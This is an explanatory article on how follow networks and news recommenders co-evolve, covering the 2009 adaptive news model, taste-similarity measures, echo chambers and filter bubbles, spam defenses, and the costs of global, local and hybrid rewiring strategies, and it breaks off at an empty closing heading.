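# How social networks and news feeds co-evolve: rewiring users toward similar tastes, and its effect on echo chambers

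## How follow links and news feeds shape each other

People on social networks get much of their news from the accounts they follow, whose posts and reposts appear in their feeds. Recommender systems, programs that predict what each person will like, choose and order the items in the feed and suggest whom to follow. If reactions to the feed also determine who follows whom, the network and the feed change in response to each other. Network researchers call this coevolution, a term that the review *Opinion dynamics* (2025) traces to biology.

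Physicists have studied a simple system of this kind since 2009. Each user receives news from a few others, and the system repeatedly replaces the least similar of them with someone whose tastes are closer. Readers come to like more of what they receive. The worry is that they also hear only from people like themselves. Whether that is a problem depends a good deal on how similarity is defined.

### The shared front page

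In *Adaptive model for recommendation of news*, Medo, Zhang and Zhou (2009) objected that sites such as Digg and Reddit let readers submit and judge stories but showed everyone the same front page. Only stories of very general interest could reach the top of that page, so a story about one town or one hobby had little chance of reaching the few people who wanted it. They proposed a model that passes news from reader to reader along links between people with similar tastes, so that a niche story could find its audience without first appealing to everyone else.

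The idea builds on collaborative filtering, a family of methods that recommend things to a person based on other people's ratings. These methods assume that people who agreed in their past evaluations tend to agree again, as Lü, Medo and colleagues (2012) explain in *Recommender Systems*. To guess whether Ana will like an article, a collaborative filter checks what people who usually agree with her thought of it, without having to analyze the article itself. An ordinary collaborative filter uses these people only as a source of ratings, but Medo and colleagues made them contacts who pass news to Ana.

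Another reason for keeping only ten links per user was to save memory. Storing a similarity score for every pair of users takes memory that grows with the square of the number of users. The simulation's 8,008 users form about 32 million pairs, while ten links per user comes to about 80,000 links.

The 2009 paper never uses the terms "filter bubble" or "echo chamber." Medo and colleagues wanted feeds to differ from one another, and they judged the system by how often readers approved of what they read and how well linked users' tastes matched. Using the model to study echo chambers therefore goes beyond the questions they asked.

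### The loop, step by step

A network is a set of nodes joined by links, and here the nodes are users. In a directed network each link points one way, so Ana can follow Ben without Ben following her. Ben is then Ana's leader, Ana is Ben's follower, and news flows from Ben to Ana. *Enhancing topology adaptation in information-sharing social networks* (Cimini, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reports that, across five sites, the share of follow links where the other user followed back ranged from 21% on FriendFeed, a microblogging service, to 79% on YouTube.

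Follow links determine which news can reach a user. When Ben submits a story, it goes to all his followers. Only those who approve of it pass it on to their own followers. If Ana doesn't follow Ben, his story reaches her only if everyone along some chain of followers between them approved of it. The story moves up her reading list if several of the people she follows approved of it. This makes her more likely to read it, because simulated users read only the top three items at a time.

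The system then compares Ana's reactions with other users' reactions to the same stories to estimate how similar their tastes are. The more often two people agree, the higher their similarity score, though the system lowers the score for pairs who have judged few stories in common.

Last, the system uses Ana's revealed taste to decide which link to replace. In the simulations this happens every ten time steps. Under the rule that Cimini and colleagues use, the system compares Ana's least similar leader with a candidate, and if the candidate is more similar to Ana, the candidate replaces that leader. Her number of leaders stays fixed. From then on she receives what the new leader approves and reacts to it, and the cycle repeats.

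In the 2009 simulation, it is possible to calculate exactly how much a reader's reaction to a story reveals about the tastes they share with its author. There are 16 possible topics, and each user likes six of them, recorded in a taste vector of sixteen ones and zeros. The population has one user for each possible selection, or 8,008 in total. A story carries the six topics its author likes and a quality score drawn at random between 0.5 and 1.5. A reader approves if the number of topics they share with the story, multiplied by its quality, is at least three. A reader who shares only two topics with an author will therefore never approve the author's own stories, while one who shares three will approve half of them and one who shares five will approve nine in ten. Cimini and colleagues call two users who share five topics taste-mates. Five is the most that two users can share, since no two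 have the same vector.

The simulation starts with leaders picked at random. Any given user shares two topics or fewer with about 61% of the others, so most of the first leaders are poor matches that rewiring can replace.

However, the system can compare Ana and Carl only on stories that both have read, and the links determine which stories those are. Even if their tastes match perfectly, the model gives them a token similarity of 0.001 when no story has reached them both. The system therefore has the most information about people who are already close to each other in the network. *Social Physics* (2026) describes a similar loop in recommenders generally. A system trained on past engagement changes what people see, which changes what they do, and the new behavior becomes the next round of training data.

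The rewiring produces homophily, the tendency of links to join similar people. Sociologists have found homophily without any algorithm, by age, class and gender, among other traits. Zhao, Sasahara and Chen (2026), in *Segregation Before Polarization*, name the two processes that govern such networks: people form links with others who resemble them (social selection), and people come to resemble those they have links with (social influence). The 2009 model contains only selection, because it assigns each user a taste vector at the start and nothing the user reads changes it.

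### Suggesting people and choosing posts

An algorithm can change what Ana reads through link recommendation, which influences whom she follows, or through feed ranking, which chooses and orders the posts she sees. Facebook uses a separate system for each. Meta's *Facebook People You May Know AI system* describes the first, which gathers profiles, such as friends of a user's friends or members of the same groups, scores each by how likely the user is to engage with it, and shows the highest scores first. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system* describes the second, which collects posts from a user's existing friends, Pages and groups, cuts them to about 500, and ranks those by predicted value.

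*Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi, Nasim and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction in a simulation whose users are language models. One version adds links before the simulation begins, and the other leaves the links unchanged but shows each post to some extra users.

In the 2009 model, the reading list works as a ranked feed, and the rewiring works as a link recommendation that users can't refuse. Facebook's friend suggestions are less forceful. They take effect only if one person sends a request and the other accepts it, and adding a new friend doesn't remove an old one.

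The model also assumes that news travels only along links, which was true of many services in 2009 but is less accurate now. Social Media Today reports that X fills its "For You" feed with posts from accounts the user follows and posts from other accounts that match the user's interests. Rewiring the follow links on such a platform would change only part of what people read. It might not make the rest more varied, since the platform also chooses those posts for their similarity to what the user already likes.

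Zhao and colleagues simulate "link-based" and "content-based" recommendation. Both methods recommend posts, although "link-based" sounds like friend suggestions. The link-based method picks recent posts by people who share many contacts with the reader, and the content-based method picks posts whose opinion is closest to the reader's. Links change only afterwards, when a user unfollows someone they disagree with and follows whoever wrote a recommended post they agree with.

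### Echo chambers, filter bubbles, segregation and polarization

Writers often use these four terms interchangeably. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) survey the computational work in *Ideological Isolation in Online Social Networks*. They report that "echo chamber" has no single agreed definition, and that researchers who disagree about whether echo chambers exist have often measured different things. The definitions below distinguish the four terms.

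Segregation is the separation of a network into groups with few links between them, regardless of what their members think. An echo chamber is a group whose members mainly follow and hear from people who share their views. Polarization is the division of a population's opinions into distant camps, however people are linked. A filter bubble occurs when algorithmic personalization narrows the content that one person sees.

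Take eight people and a plan for a new road, with opinions running from −1 (firmly against) to +1 (firmly in favor).

Suppose they live in two villages, and everyone follows the three others in their own village and nobody outside it. Each village has two firm supporters and two firm opponents. The network is completely segregated, but there is no echo chamber, because each person follows one neighbor who agrees with them and two who don't. *Opinion dynamics* makes the same distinction, noting that a network can have clear communities while neighbors' opinions are uncorrelated.

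If everyone in both villages instead follows two people who agree with them and two who disagree, opinions are still as polarized as the scale allows, with four people at each end, but the network is no longer segregated. *Echo chamber formation sharpened by priority users* (2023) describes polarized populations both on divided networks and on networks with many ties between opponents. The spread of opinions alone can't distinguish the two cases.

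Echo chambers can also exist without polarization. If the villages are closed again, with everyone in one at +0.1 and everyone in the other at +0.3, all eight people hear only from those who share their view, but the two views are only slightly apart. Zhao and colleagues argue that this can be an early stage, with people's surroundings becoming uniform well before the whole population splits. Some researchers would not yet call it an echo chamber. *Coherent belief and opinion propagation produces more echo chambers* (2026) requires that members reinforce one another's views as well as share them and keep apart from outsiders.

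A filter bubble can form around a single user. Suppose Ana follows accounts that post about football, gardening and the road, but clicks mostly on football. The ranking algorithm shows her more football until she sees nothing else, though her links and everyone's opinions stay the same. Eli Pariser coined the term for digital environments in which algorithms restrict exposure to diverse viewpoints. A later definition by Michiels and colleagues, quoted in *Change Your Perspective, Widen Your Worldview!* (2025), also covers Ana's feed, because it includes any decrease over time in the variety of a user's recommendations, whether in viewpoints, topics or something else. *Understanding the Information Cocoon* (2025) likewise places filter bubbles at the level of the individual and echo chambers at the level of the group. An echo chamber can also form without an algorithm, as when four opponents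 of the road choose to follow only one another and read their posts in order of time.

*Social Physics* cites a "diversity paradox" in which recommenders make each person's choices more varied but make the choices of the population as a whole less varied. This is closer to the shared front page that Medo and colleagues disliked than to what Pariser feared.

### Taste and opinion

The rewiring models are about taste, meaning which topics someone likes to read about, while most of the public worry about echo chambers is about opinion, meaning which side someone takes on a topic.

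Matching users by taste can give them leaders they disagree with. Ana and Ben, for example, both read everything they can find on nuclear power, but Ana wants more reactors and Ben wants the existing ones closed. Their taste vectors both have a one for that topic, so the model can make Ben Ana's leader if their other interests match. Carl agrees with Ana about reactors but reads only about cycling, so the model will not connect them. Matching by taste won't always pair people who disagree, because interests and opinions often go together. Someone who reads every story about hunting probably leans one way on gun laws.

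The literature blurs the distinction between taste and opinion. Cimini and colleagues use "opinion" to mean only whether a user likes a news item, which depends on how many topics the two share. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Recommendation-Network Co-evolution in Social Platforms* (2025) simulates users with topic preferences and reports "echo chamber indicators", namely tighter clustering, stronger division into communities and a smaller range of topics seen. These are reasonable signs of segregation and narrowing content, but they don't show that anyone has stopped hearing the other side of an argument.

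The distinction also limits what the rewiring simulations can find. Taste vectors never change, so the spread of tastes in the population is the same at the end of a run as at the beginning. The simulations can therefore show users sorting into separate groups (segregation) but not their tastes moving further apart (polarization), so they can't rule out that rewiring causes polarization. Testing that requires a model such as the one by Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues, where each user's opinion is a number between −1 and +1 that can shift with every post the user receives.

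In a working system, shared tastes are harder to distinguish from shared opinions. The model's only information about users is what they approve and disapprove. The simulation is programmed so that a disapproval always means the story was off-topic or poor, but a real reader may reject a good article on a favorite subject because they disagree with it. If enough readers do this, the similarity score starts to measure opinion, rewiring starts to separate people by opinion, and the operator can't detect the change from the ratings alone.

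## Estimating taste similarity and scoring the news

The system estimates how similar Ana's tastes are to those of each of her contacts from an incomplete record of likes and dislikes. These estimates determine which leader she loses at the next rewiring and which stories top her reading list. Researchers have tried more than a dozen ways of calculating them, and the results differ a good deal.

### The agreement formula

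Medo and colleagues started from the simplest estimate. If Ana and Ben have both rated N stories and gave the same verdict on A of them, their rate of agreement is A/N. But small samples produce extreme rates. Two people with a single story in common agree either always or never, so ranking by the raw rate would fill Ana's list of leaders with people who had agreed with her once or twice by luck. Chance typically shifts a rate measured over N stories by a proportion of about 1/√N, so Medo and colleagues reduced the estimate by that much:

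s = (A/N) × (1 − 1/√N)

Say Ana has agreed with Ben on 8 stories out of 10 and with Carl on 70 out of 100. Ben's score is 0.8 × 0.68, or 0.55. Carl's is 0.7 × 0.9, or 0.63, so Carl ranks higher despite his lower rate of agreement. If Ben and Ana keep agreeing at the same rate, they will reach 20 out of 25, which will raise Ben's score to 0.64, just above Carl's current 0.63.

The penalty is a rule of thumb, and it is harsh on close matches. The standard error of an 80% rate over 10 stories is about 13 percentage points, but the formula subtracts 25 points. At a 95% rate, it subtracts more than four standard errors. The system is therefore slow to recognize users with very similar tastes, but it makes fewer false matches. Medo and colleagues tried stronger and weaker penalties and got the best results with this one.

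Some standard measures lack this protection. Cosine similarity treats two people's ratings as arrows and measures the angle between them. According to *Consensus-Driven Group Recommendation on Sparse Explicit Feedback* (2026), it gives a perfect score of 1 to two users who have rated only one item in common.

Two people with no stories in common get the default score of 0.001 because the formula is undefined for them. The default has to be above zero because every user's first leaders are strangers, and their stories need some score to get onto the reading list. It has to be small so that those stories rank below anything from a leader with a record of agreement. Under the original rule, two people with exactly one shared story scored zero, lower than strangers, even if they agreed on it. Cimini and colleagues fixed this by using the default for one shared story as well.

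### From similarity to a reading list

To score a story for Ana, the system adds up her similarity to each leader who approved it and then discounts the total for age:

R = (1 − 1/τ)^age × (sum of s over the leaders who approved the story)

The constant τ sets how fast a story's score decays. At the usual value of 10, a story loses a tenth of its score at every time step. Suppose Ben and Carl have both approved a story submitted five steps ago. Their similarities add up to 1.18, which five steps of decay reduce by a factor of 0.59 to 0.70. A new story from Carl alone scores 0.63, so Ana sees the older one first. One step later, the older story's score has dropped to just under 0.63, and a new story from Carl would rank above it.

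The sum reflects the idea that Ana is more likely to enjoy a story that several of her leaders enjoyed. It also lets groups of accounts work together to raise a story's score. Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2011) prevented this in *Effective Mechanism for Social Recommendation of News* by scoring each story with the similarity of only one leader who forwarded it, however many did.

A story's age is counted from its submission, so a story that reaches Ana through a long chain of followers arrives with its score already reduced. The decay therefore promotes news from nearby in the network, as Cimini, Medo and colleagues (2010) note in *Heterogeneity, quality, and reputation in an adaptive recommendation model*. It never reorders two stories already on the list, because both scores shrink by the same proportion.

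The 2009 model decayed scores differently. When a user had more than ten stories waiting, the system subtracted 0.1 from each score at every step and deleted any story that reached zero. To test the effect of decay, Medo and colleagues released ten excellent stories into a nearly settled network. Without decay, the stories sat in queues for a long time before people read them, while very strong decay could delete them before they reached their audience. The later version shrinks scores but never to zero, so an old story remains available to a reader who has nothing better waiting.

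Cimini and colleagues compared the adaptive network with ordinary collaborative filtering, which averages all users' ratings, weighted by similarity. The ordinary filter can score almost any story for almost anyone. With weak decay, it mostly recommended old stories that were already popular. With strong decay, freshness outweighed similarity and its precision fell. The adaptive network was clearly more precise on fresh news, but a collaborative filter that used only each person's ten most similar users did nearly as well. Most of the gain in precision therefore seems to come from relying on a few similar users. The network adds a more efficient way to find those users and deliver their news.

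### What a leader's likes reveal

The agreement formula counts a shared dislike as equal to a shared like, but the two are not equally reliable in a network where people forward only what they like. Ana receives every story Ben likes and may then rate it, but she receives a story he dislikes only if another of her leaders approved it, usually later and with a lower score. The stories they have both rated therefore over-represent the ones Ben liked. *The Role of Taste Affinity in Agent-Based Models for Social Recommendation* (Cimini, Zeng and colleagues, 2013) tested a measure that used only shared dislikes, and it performed poorly.

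Many shared dislikes can also make two users look similar when they have no interests in common. Suppose news falls into ten categories, and Ana likes only science while Ben likes only football. If both rate the same ten stories, one from each category, they agree on eight, because neither likes the other eight categories. The formula gives them a similarity of 0.55, the same as in the earlier example with Ana and Ben.

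*Adaptive social recommendation in a multiple category landscape* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2012) simulated this situation with ten categories and users who liked at most four. Under the agreement formula, readers approved of 45.3% of what they read, compared with 13.6% for stories picked at random. The paper then tested a measure based only on the stories the leader liked, which subtracts the share the follower disliked from the share the follower liked. Approval rose to 54.5%. A network built directly from the users' hidden tastes reached 65.5%, so the new measure closed a little under half of the gap between the agreement formula and that network.

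This like-minus-dislike measure is asymmetric, so Ben can be a good leader for Ana while she is a bad one for him. Suppose both have read the same 100 stories. Ben approved 30 of them, and Ana approved 60, including 28 of Ben's 30. If Ben were Ana's leader, he would have sent her 28 stories she liked and 2 she didn't, for a score of 26/30, or 0.87, before any penalty for small samples. Ana would have sent Ben 28 he liked and 32 he didn't, for a score of −4/60, or −0.07. Plain agreement, the share of matching verdicts, is 66 out of 100 in both directions.

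### The 2013 comparison

The most thorough test is the 2013 study, in which Cimini and colleagues ran the same rewiring system with fifteen similarity measures. In one simulation, every user liked six of 14 topics. In the other, each of the 3,498 users liked between four and eight of 12 topics. They report precision, the share of recommended items that the user would like, and recall, the share of all the items the user would like that the system recommends.

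When everyone had the same scope, the like-minus-dislike measure had 47.7% precision, barely better than the 45.8% for plain agreement. When scope varied, its precision was 66.3%, compared with 61.5% for plain agreement. Another asymmetric measure had 66.7% precision but only 11.3% recall, partly because it left many users without followers. The table lists precision first and recall second, in percent. The Jaccard coefficient is the number of items both people liked divided by the number that at least one of them liked.

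| Measure | Simulation, varied scope | MovieLens | Netflix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random recommendation (precision only) | 29.6 | 61.7 | 59.8 |
| Plain agreement | 61.5 / 21.9 | 77.7 / 79.8 | 76.2 / 82.9 |
| Jaccard coefficient | 50.2 / 10.3 | 70.7 / 52.0 | 66.8 / 57.0 |
| Share of leader's likes that the follower liked | 59.8 / 12.5 | 78.4 / 59.0 | 82.2 / 69.0 |
| The same share, minus the share disliked | 66.3 / 19.3 | 88.1 / 55.7 | 96.1 / 66.8 |

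The last two columns come from real film ratings. Cimini and colleagues took random samples of 1,000 people from MovieLens, a film recommendation site, and from Netflix, and treated four or five stars as a like and anything lower as a dislike. They assigned each person the ten most similar people as leaders and recommended every film those leaders had liked. News travelled only one link, with no decay.

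The jump to 96.1% on Netflix probably overstates the winning measure's advantage. As Cimini and colleagues describe it, the test used the same ratings to choose the leaders and to grade their recommendations. A measure that adds points for liked films and subtracts them for disliked ones nearly selects for precision directly, so it was bound to do well on ratings it had already used. A fair test would hide some ratings until after the leaders were chosen. The simulated gain of about five points, which comes with a small loss of recall, is a safer guide to what someone building such a system might get.

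The results contradict Wei and colleagues, who wrote that the choice of measure doesn't affect how the system behaves, even if the measure is asymmetric. The approval rule in their simulation may explain this. Users approved a story if it matched their tastes on at least seven of 13 topics, counting topics absent from both as matches. Under that rule every user approves exactly half of all possible stories, so no user is pickier than another and there is no such difference for an asymmetric measure to reflect. Real readers surely differ in how picky they are. The film ratings also looked more like the simulation with varied scope, in that follower counts varied widely and few links ran both ways.

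### Why narrow interests make good filters

The asymmetric measure does well because it picks selective leaders. If Ben cares only about music and sport, he forwards only those stories, so Ana, who likes music, sport, politics and economics, will enjoy most of what he forwards. In the 2013 simulation with varied scope, the correlation between a user's number of liked topics and number of followers was −0.74 under the like-minus-dislike measure and 0.18 under plain agreement. Users with broad tastes forward so many stories that they build up a common record with almost everyone, and plain agreement doesn't penalize them enough for the stories others dislike.

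Professional news organizations would be at a disadvantage for the same reason. An agency that joined as an ordinary user would post on every subject, and most followers would reject much of its output. Medo and colleagues expected the system to move those followers to more specialized sources, however good the agency's reporting was.

Ana's ten leaders may all be narrow in the same way. She would then get plenty of sport and no politics, and be satisfied with nearly all of it. Chen and colleagues measured how evenly people's reading was spread over their favorite categories, using an entropy scale on which zero means that each person reads about only one. Entropy fell from 0.577 under plain agreement to 0.153 under the like-minus-dislike measure. When they subtracted from each candidate's score the average overlap between the candidate's likes and those of the user's other leaders, entropy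 rose to 0.472, while approval fell only from 54.5% to 53.8%.

The finding that narrow users filter best depends partly on how these models define taste. *Emergence of scale-free leadership structure in social recommender systems* (Zhou, Medo and colleagues, 2011) found the opposite, with broad-minded users becoming the popular leaders. In its model, each topic of a story also has a quality, good or bad, and users with broad interests notice more of these qualities. This makes them better judges of stories, whereas broad users in the other models are just easier to please. None of these simulations can settle which assumption is closer to the truth for real news readers.

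### When the only data are clicks

Wei and colleagues designed their version for the many platforms that have no dislike button, or one that few people use. It uses the Pearson correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether two people's ratings tend to be high and low on the same items. A click counts as one and everything else as zero, so an article that Ana hated is scored the same as one she never saw.

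In *Theoretically Sound Item Similarity Measures for Recommender Systems*, Daniëls, De Pauw and Goethals (2026) argue that a missing click should count as missing information. They measured similarity between articles, but from the same kind of record of who clicked what. On a news dataset with 267,545 readers, a measure that learns only from observed clicks had a recall of 16.8% in its first ten recommendations, against 15.0% for cosine similarity. Unlike the 2013 film test, this one hid part of each test reader's history. The new measure also needed smoothing, which adds small artificial counts so that a pair with no shared clicks doesn't get an extreme score. This does roughly what the 1 − 1/√N penalty does for agreement.

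Clicks can also suggest shared taste where there is none. *Do Similarity Measures Measure Similarity?* (Favier, Daniëls and colleagues, 2026) describes an imaginary service whose users all pick films at random. Half of them have a 1% chance of watching any given film, and the other half have a 20% chance. Any two films then appear in the same viewing history 1.82 times as often as expected by chance, only because heavy viewers watch more of everything. In one set of MovieLens ratings, differences in user activity accounted for about 81% of the departure from chance across pairs of films, though they did little to explain which pairs stood out.

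If some stories attract clicks from 20% of readers and others from 1%, any two readers will seem to have something in common. A system that matches people by their clicks should therefore give less weight to a shared click on the day's biggest story than to one on an obscure story.

### Noisy ratings

Real people misjudge stories, press the wrong button and change their minds. When Medo and colleagues added random errors to the ratings, the amount by which the mismatch between users and their leaders exceeded its lowest possible level grew more than tenfold, but the share of stories that readers approved fell by less than 20%. Leaders evidently don't have to be ideal matches to forward news that readers mostly like.

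Noise also affects who gets followers. Someone who rates at random agrees with everybody about half the time, so their similarity to any other user settles near 0.5 and better-matched candidates overtake them. In the 2010 simulations, Cimini and colleagues found that the most popular leaders were both accurate and very active. Activity helped because heavy users soon had rated stories in common with many others. As a side effect, two people with nearly the same tastes who followed different heavy users rarely read the same stories, so the system never detected how similar they were.

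No formula can remove this noise entirely. *Understand your Users, An Ensemble Learning Framework for Natural Noise Filtering* (2025) describes what recommender researchers call a "magic barrier," a point past which accuracy stops improving because the ratings are inconsistent.

### Spammers and the reputation remedy

The network has some natural resistance to spam. A junk story goes only to the spammer's own followers, and if they all reject it, it spreads no further. Those rejections also lower the spammer's similarity to the followers, who soon stop following the spammer. Accounts that like everything or dislike everything agree mainly with one another and gradually form small, separate groups.

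However, Cimini and colleagues found that spammers can post rubbish and still keep their followers by rating other people's stories sensibly. Similarity depends on all the stories two users have both rated, whoever wrote them, so sensible ratings can keep a spammer similar to many users. In the simulations, the quality of what users posted had no effect on how many followers they had.

Their remedy gives each user a reputation, r. To calculate it, the system takes the share of all users who liked each story the person submitted, averages these shares and applies the usual penalty for small samples. It then replaces similarity with a mixture:

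s′ = m × s + (1 − m) × r

Suppose Carl, whose similarity to Ana is 0.63, is such a spammer, with a reputation of 0.02. Ben has a similarity of 0.55 and a reputation of 0.30. With m at 0.7, Carl's score is 0.45 and Ben's is 0.47, so Ben moves ahead. An m near 0.7 gives the most protection against spammers with no measured loss of approval. In the simulations, approval was practically the same for any m between 0.7 and 1, and at about 0.7 the worst contributors could lose all their followers. Below that, approval fell because people were getting good stories that didn't suit them.

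The average may hide a loss for some users. Because the formula counts likes as a share of all users, an excellent reporter covering one small town might never score above 0.01, which is lower than Carl's score. Reputation then brings back some of the bias toward general interest that the model was meant to remove. The obvious fix is to count only the people who rated each story, but Cimini and colleagues found that this separated good contributors from bad ones less well.

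An account that has submitted nothing has a reputation of zero. This is hard on newcomers, but it is meant to keep cheats from gaining anything by opening new accounts. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) describes an earlier system, Sporas, that starts newcomers at the minimum for the same reason.

*Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) examines reputation for the volunteers who rate fact-checking notes on X. A rater's reputation collapses if they vote with a partisan bloc, rate at random or give every note the same rating. Patient attackers are harder to stop, because they could rate honestly for a long time and then use their reputation against a few chosen targets. *Hijacking online reviews* (Fujisaki and Yang, 2026), which simulates a single malicious reviewer, found that attacks do more harm where honest ratings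 are scarce. This suggests that a news network is most vulnerable early on, when few people have rated anything.

These defenses all use ratings and ignore the content of stories. *SemanticShield* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) combines the two for online shops. It first screens accounts for suspicious behavior, which takes little compute, and then has a language model check the titles and descriptions of the items those accounts promote. A news network could do the same with the text of its stories, and might then catch Carl before his stories reach his followers.

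## Choosing new leaders: global, random, local and hybrid rewiring

The system uses similarity scores to find the leader who suits Ana least, but it still has to decide where to look for a better one. It could compare her with every other user, with one user drawn at random, or with people already close to her in the network. This choice largely determines how much computation rewiring takes. It also determines which users can ever become her leaders.

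### The replacement rule

Cimini and colleagues used the same rule for every strategy in their 2011 comparison. Every ten time steps, the system goes through these steps for each user:

1. Find the user's least similar leader.
2. Draw a candidate from the candidate pool, the set of users that the strategy allows.
3. Compare the candidate's similarity to the user with that leader's.
4. Swap them if the candidate's score is higher. Otherwise, change nothing.

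The candidate pool has to leave out people the user already follows, as Medo and colleagues specified for random draws. Otherwise, a search for the most similar user would often return an existing leader.

Each round replaces at most one leader, so a user with ten poor leaders needs at least ten rounds, or 100 time steps, to replace them all. The rule doesn't limit how many followers a user can have. The average is ten, but the number may range from none to thousands.

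### One example, four strategies

Suppose Ana has only three leaders: Carl, with a similarity to her of 0.63, Ben at 0.55 and Dora at 0.30. One of Carl's leaders, Eve, has a similarity of 0.50 to Ana. Finn, at 0.70, is three steps away from Ana, because Eve follows him but Ana's leaders don't. Nobody else outside Ana's list of leaders scores above 0.50. Dora is Ana's least similar leader, so she is the one who may be replaced in the first round under every strategy.

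Global rewiring picks the most similar candidate from the whole network. For Ana, that is Finn, who replaces Dora. In the next round, the best remaining candidate is Eve, but her similarity to Ana is 0.50, lower than Ben's 0.55, so Ana keeps Finn, Carl and Ben.

Random rewiring also draws from the whole network, but the system picks one user at random, regardless of score. In a network of 3,003 users, the chance of drawing Finn in any round is about 1 in 3,000. A drawn user who scores 0.40 replaces Dora, but one who scores 0.20 does not.

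Local rewiring picks the most similar user from a small neighborhood around Ana. If the neighborhood consists of her leaders' leaders, the best candidate is Eve, who replaces Dora. Finn is outside this neighborhood at first, but he enters it once Ana follows Eve, because Eve follows him. In the next round he replaces Eve, who at 0.50 is now the least similar of Ana's three leaders. Ana ends up with the same leaders as under global rewiring, one round later.

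A single different link can stop local search early. Suppose Eve doesn't follow Finn, and his only follower is Gus, another of Carl's leaders. Gus's similarity to Ana is 0.20, so she will never adopt Gus, and Finn stays three steps away. The search stops at Carl, Ben and Eve, even though Finn is a better match. Only a change in someone else's links, such as Carl following Finn, could bring him closer. Cimini and colleagues compared this situation in 2010 to an optimization program that gets stuck because every small change makes the result worse.

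Hybrid rewiring addresses this by using random draws in 10% of cases and local search in the rest, so every user in the network stays a possible candidate. Ana's own chance of drawing Finn, whom local search can't reach, is only about 1 in 30,000 per round, but he also comes within reach if one of her leaders draws him and starts following him.

All four strategies need a record of shared ratings. If Finn and Ana had too few stories in common, he would have only the default score, and even global rewiring would choose Dora instead. Global rewiring therefore effectively chooses among the users the system has enough evidence about, and there are almost none at the start of a run.

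### Which neighbors to search

Cimini and colleagues (2011) sorted the people near a user, such as Ana, into groups. Her leaders and followers are one step away. The second layer, two steps away, contains four groups, which can overlap.

| Candidates | Relation to Ana | Reason to consider them |
|---|---|---|
| Followers | They receive what she approves | If they like her news, she may like theirs |
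| Leaders' leaders | Their news reaches her through a leader | They may be the source of news she already likes |
| Leaders' followers | They share a leader with her | They get news from the same person |
| Followers' leaders | They share a follower with her | The same reader finds both of them useful |
| Followers' followers | Her news reaches them through a follower | They may like some of what she approves |

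The paper makes this argument explicitly for followers and leaders' leaders, and extends it to the other groups by analogy. It also notes that many follow links in real networks are mutual, which supports searching among followers, and that people who share a contact are unusually likely to be linked, which supports searching among leaders' leaders.

The argument for considering followers as candidate leaders is weaker when similarity is asymmetric, because Ana may be a bad leader for someone who is a good leader for her. In the 2013 simulations by Cimini and colleagues, under the like-minus-dislike measure, 81% of links ran both ways when everyone liked the same number of topics, but only 47% did when that number varied. Followers are still worth checking, because in a random network of that size well under 1% of links would run both ways. But part of the 47% comes from the rewiring method,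 which included followers among the candidates.

Adding followers to the candidate pool also helps users who have no followers themselves. Such a user can't be anyone's leader's leader, so a purely local search among leaders' leaders will never select them, however good their taste. But they follow ten people, and each of those ten will consider them as a leader if the pool includes followers.

Followers make a poor pool on their own, since a user has only ten on average. Leaders' leaders are more numerous. Ana's ten leaders have ten leaders each, which gives at most 100 candidates. The true number is smaller because of overlaps, and Cimini and colleagues estimate it as

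L × [L − r − (L − 1)(c + Lq/2)]

Here L is the number of leaders per user. The term r, the share of links that run both ways, removes Ana herself, who turns up whenever one of her leaders also follows her. The clustering coefficient c, which measures how often people linked to the same user are also linked to each other, removes candidates Ana already follows. The probability q that four users form a closed square corrects for people the search reaches through two different leaders. In a network that had settled, r was 0.61 and c was 0.25, which leaves about 71 candidates before the correction for squares.

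Searching the whole second layer gives up to about 400 candidates if followers are spread evenly. Cimini and colleagues found that this was not substantially better than searching leaders' leaders plus followers, and they used that smaller pool in their later work. Searching further out takes much more computation, because each extra step multiplies the pool by about L. With ten leaders per user, four steps would give up to 10,000 candidates, more than the simulated population.

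The even spread of followers is a big assumption. If Ben has 5,000 followers, as many accounts in real networks do, a pool that includes leaders' followers gives Ana 5,000 candidates from him alone. *Scaling Graph Neural Networks for Friend Recommendation* (Utushkin, Ovsiannikov and D'yakonov, 2026) describes a friend-ranking system at VK, a Russian social network, whose graph has 194 million users and 28 billion friendships. Two steps from a single user can reach tens of millions of people, so the system samples a fixed number of neighbors at each step. A news network that searches against the direction of its links would need a similar limit, but a search restricted to leaders' leaders wouldn't, because each user has a fixed number of leaders.

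### What one round costs

The main computation in a round is comparing the rating histories of pairs of users. Let U be the number of users and L the number of leaders each user has.

Global rewiring compares every pair of users. The agreement formula gives the same score in both directions, so one round with U users takes U(U − 1)/2 comparisons. An asymmetric measure needs two scores per pair, but the system can calculate both in one pass through the two users' histories.

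Local rewiring compares each user with the L leaders of each of their L leaders. That takes L² comparisons per user and UL² for a network of U users, minus any overlaps. Adding followers brings the total to about U(L² + L). Random rewiring takes one comparison per user, or U in total. These counts assume that the system already has each user's similarity to their current leaders, since it needs those scores to rank the news.

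| Strategy | Comparisons per round | 3,003 users | 10 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | U(U − 1)/2 | 4,507,503 | about 50 trillion |
| Local (leaders' leaders) | at most UL² | 300,300 | 1 billion |
| Hybrid (10% random) | at most 0.9UL² + 0.1U | 270,570 | 901 million |
| Random | U | 3,003 | 10 million |

The last two columns assume ten leaders per user. In the small network, global rewiring takes 15 times as many comparisons as local rewiring, but any laptop can handle either. With ten million users, it takes 50,000 times as many. A machine that makes a million comparisons per second would need about 19 months for one global round, 17 minutes for a local one and ten seconds for a random one. Doubling the number of users doubles the number of comparisons for local and random rewiring but quadruples it for global rewiring.

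Cimini and colleagues wrote that local rewiring is faster than global rewiring as long as L² is smaller than U, where L is the number of leaders per user and U is the number of users. Global rewiring needs to compare each pair of users only once, so the break-even point is closer to L² = U/2. With 3,003 users, local rewiring is faster up to about 38 leaders per user. With ten million users, the limit is above 2,000 leaders, so the condition hardly matters in practice.

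The counts give every comparison the same weight, but comparing two people who have rated thousands of stories takes longer than comparing two newcomers. An operator can skip pairs with no stories in common by keeping a list of who rated each story. This avoids many comparisons when people read different things, but very few when everyone has read the day's biggest story.

Local search has another practical advantage in systems without a central server. In the peer-to-peer design that Wei and colleagues describe, each user's machine can store their click history, and other machines retrieve it to calculate similarities. Ana's machine can retrieve the histories of about a hundred users, as local search requires, but not those of ten million.

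### Two cheaper variants

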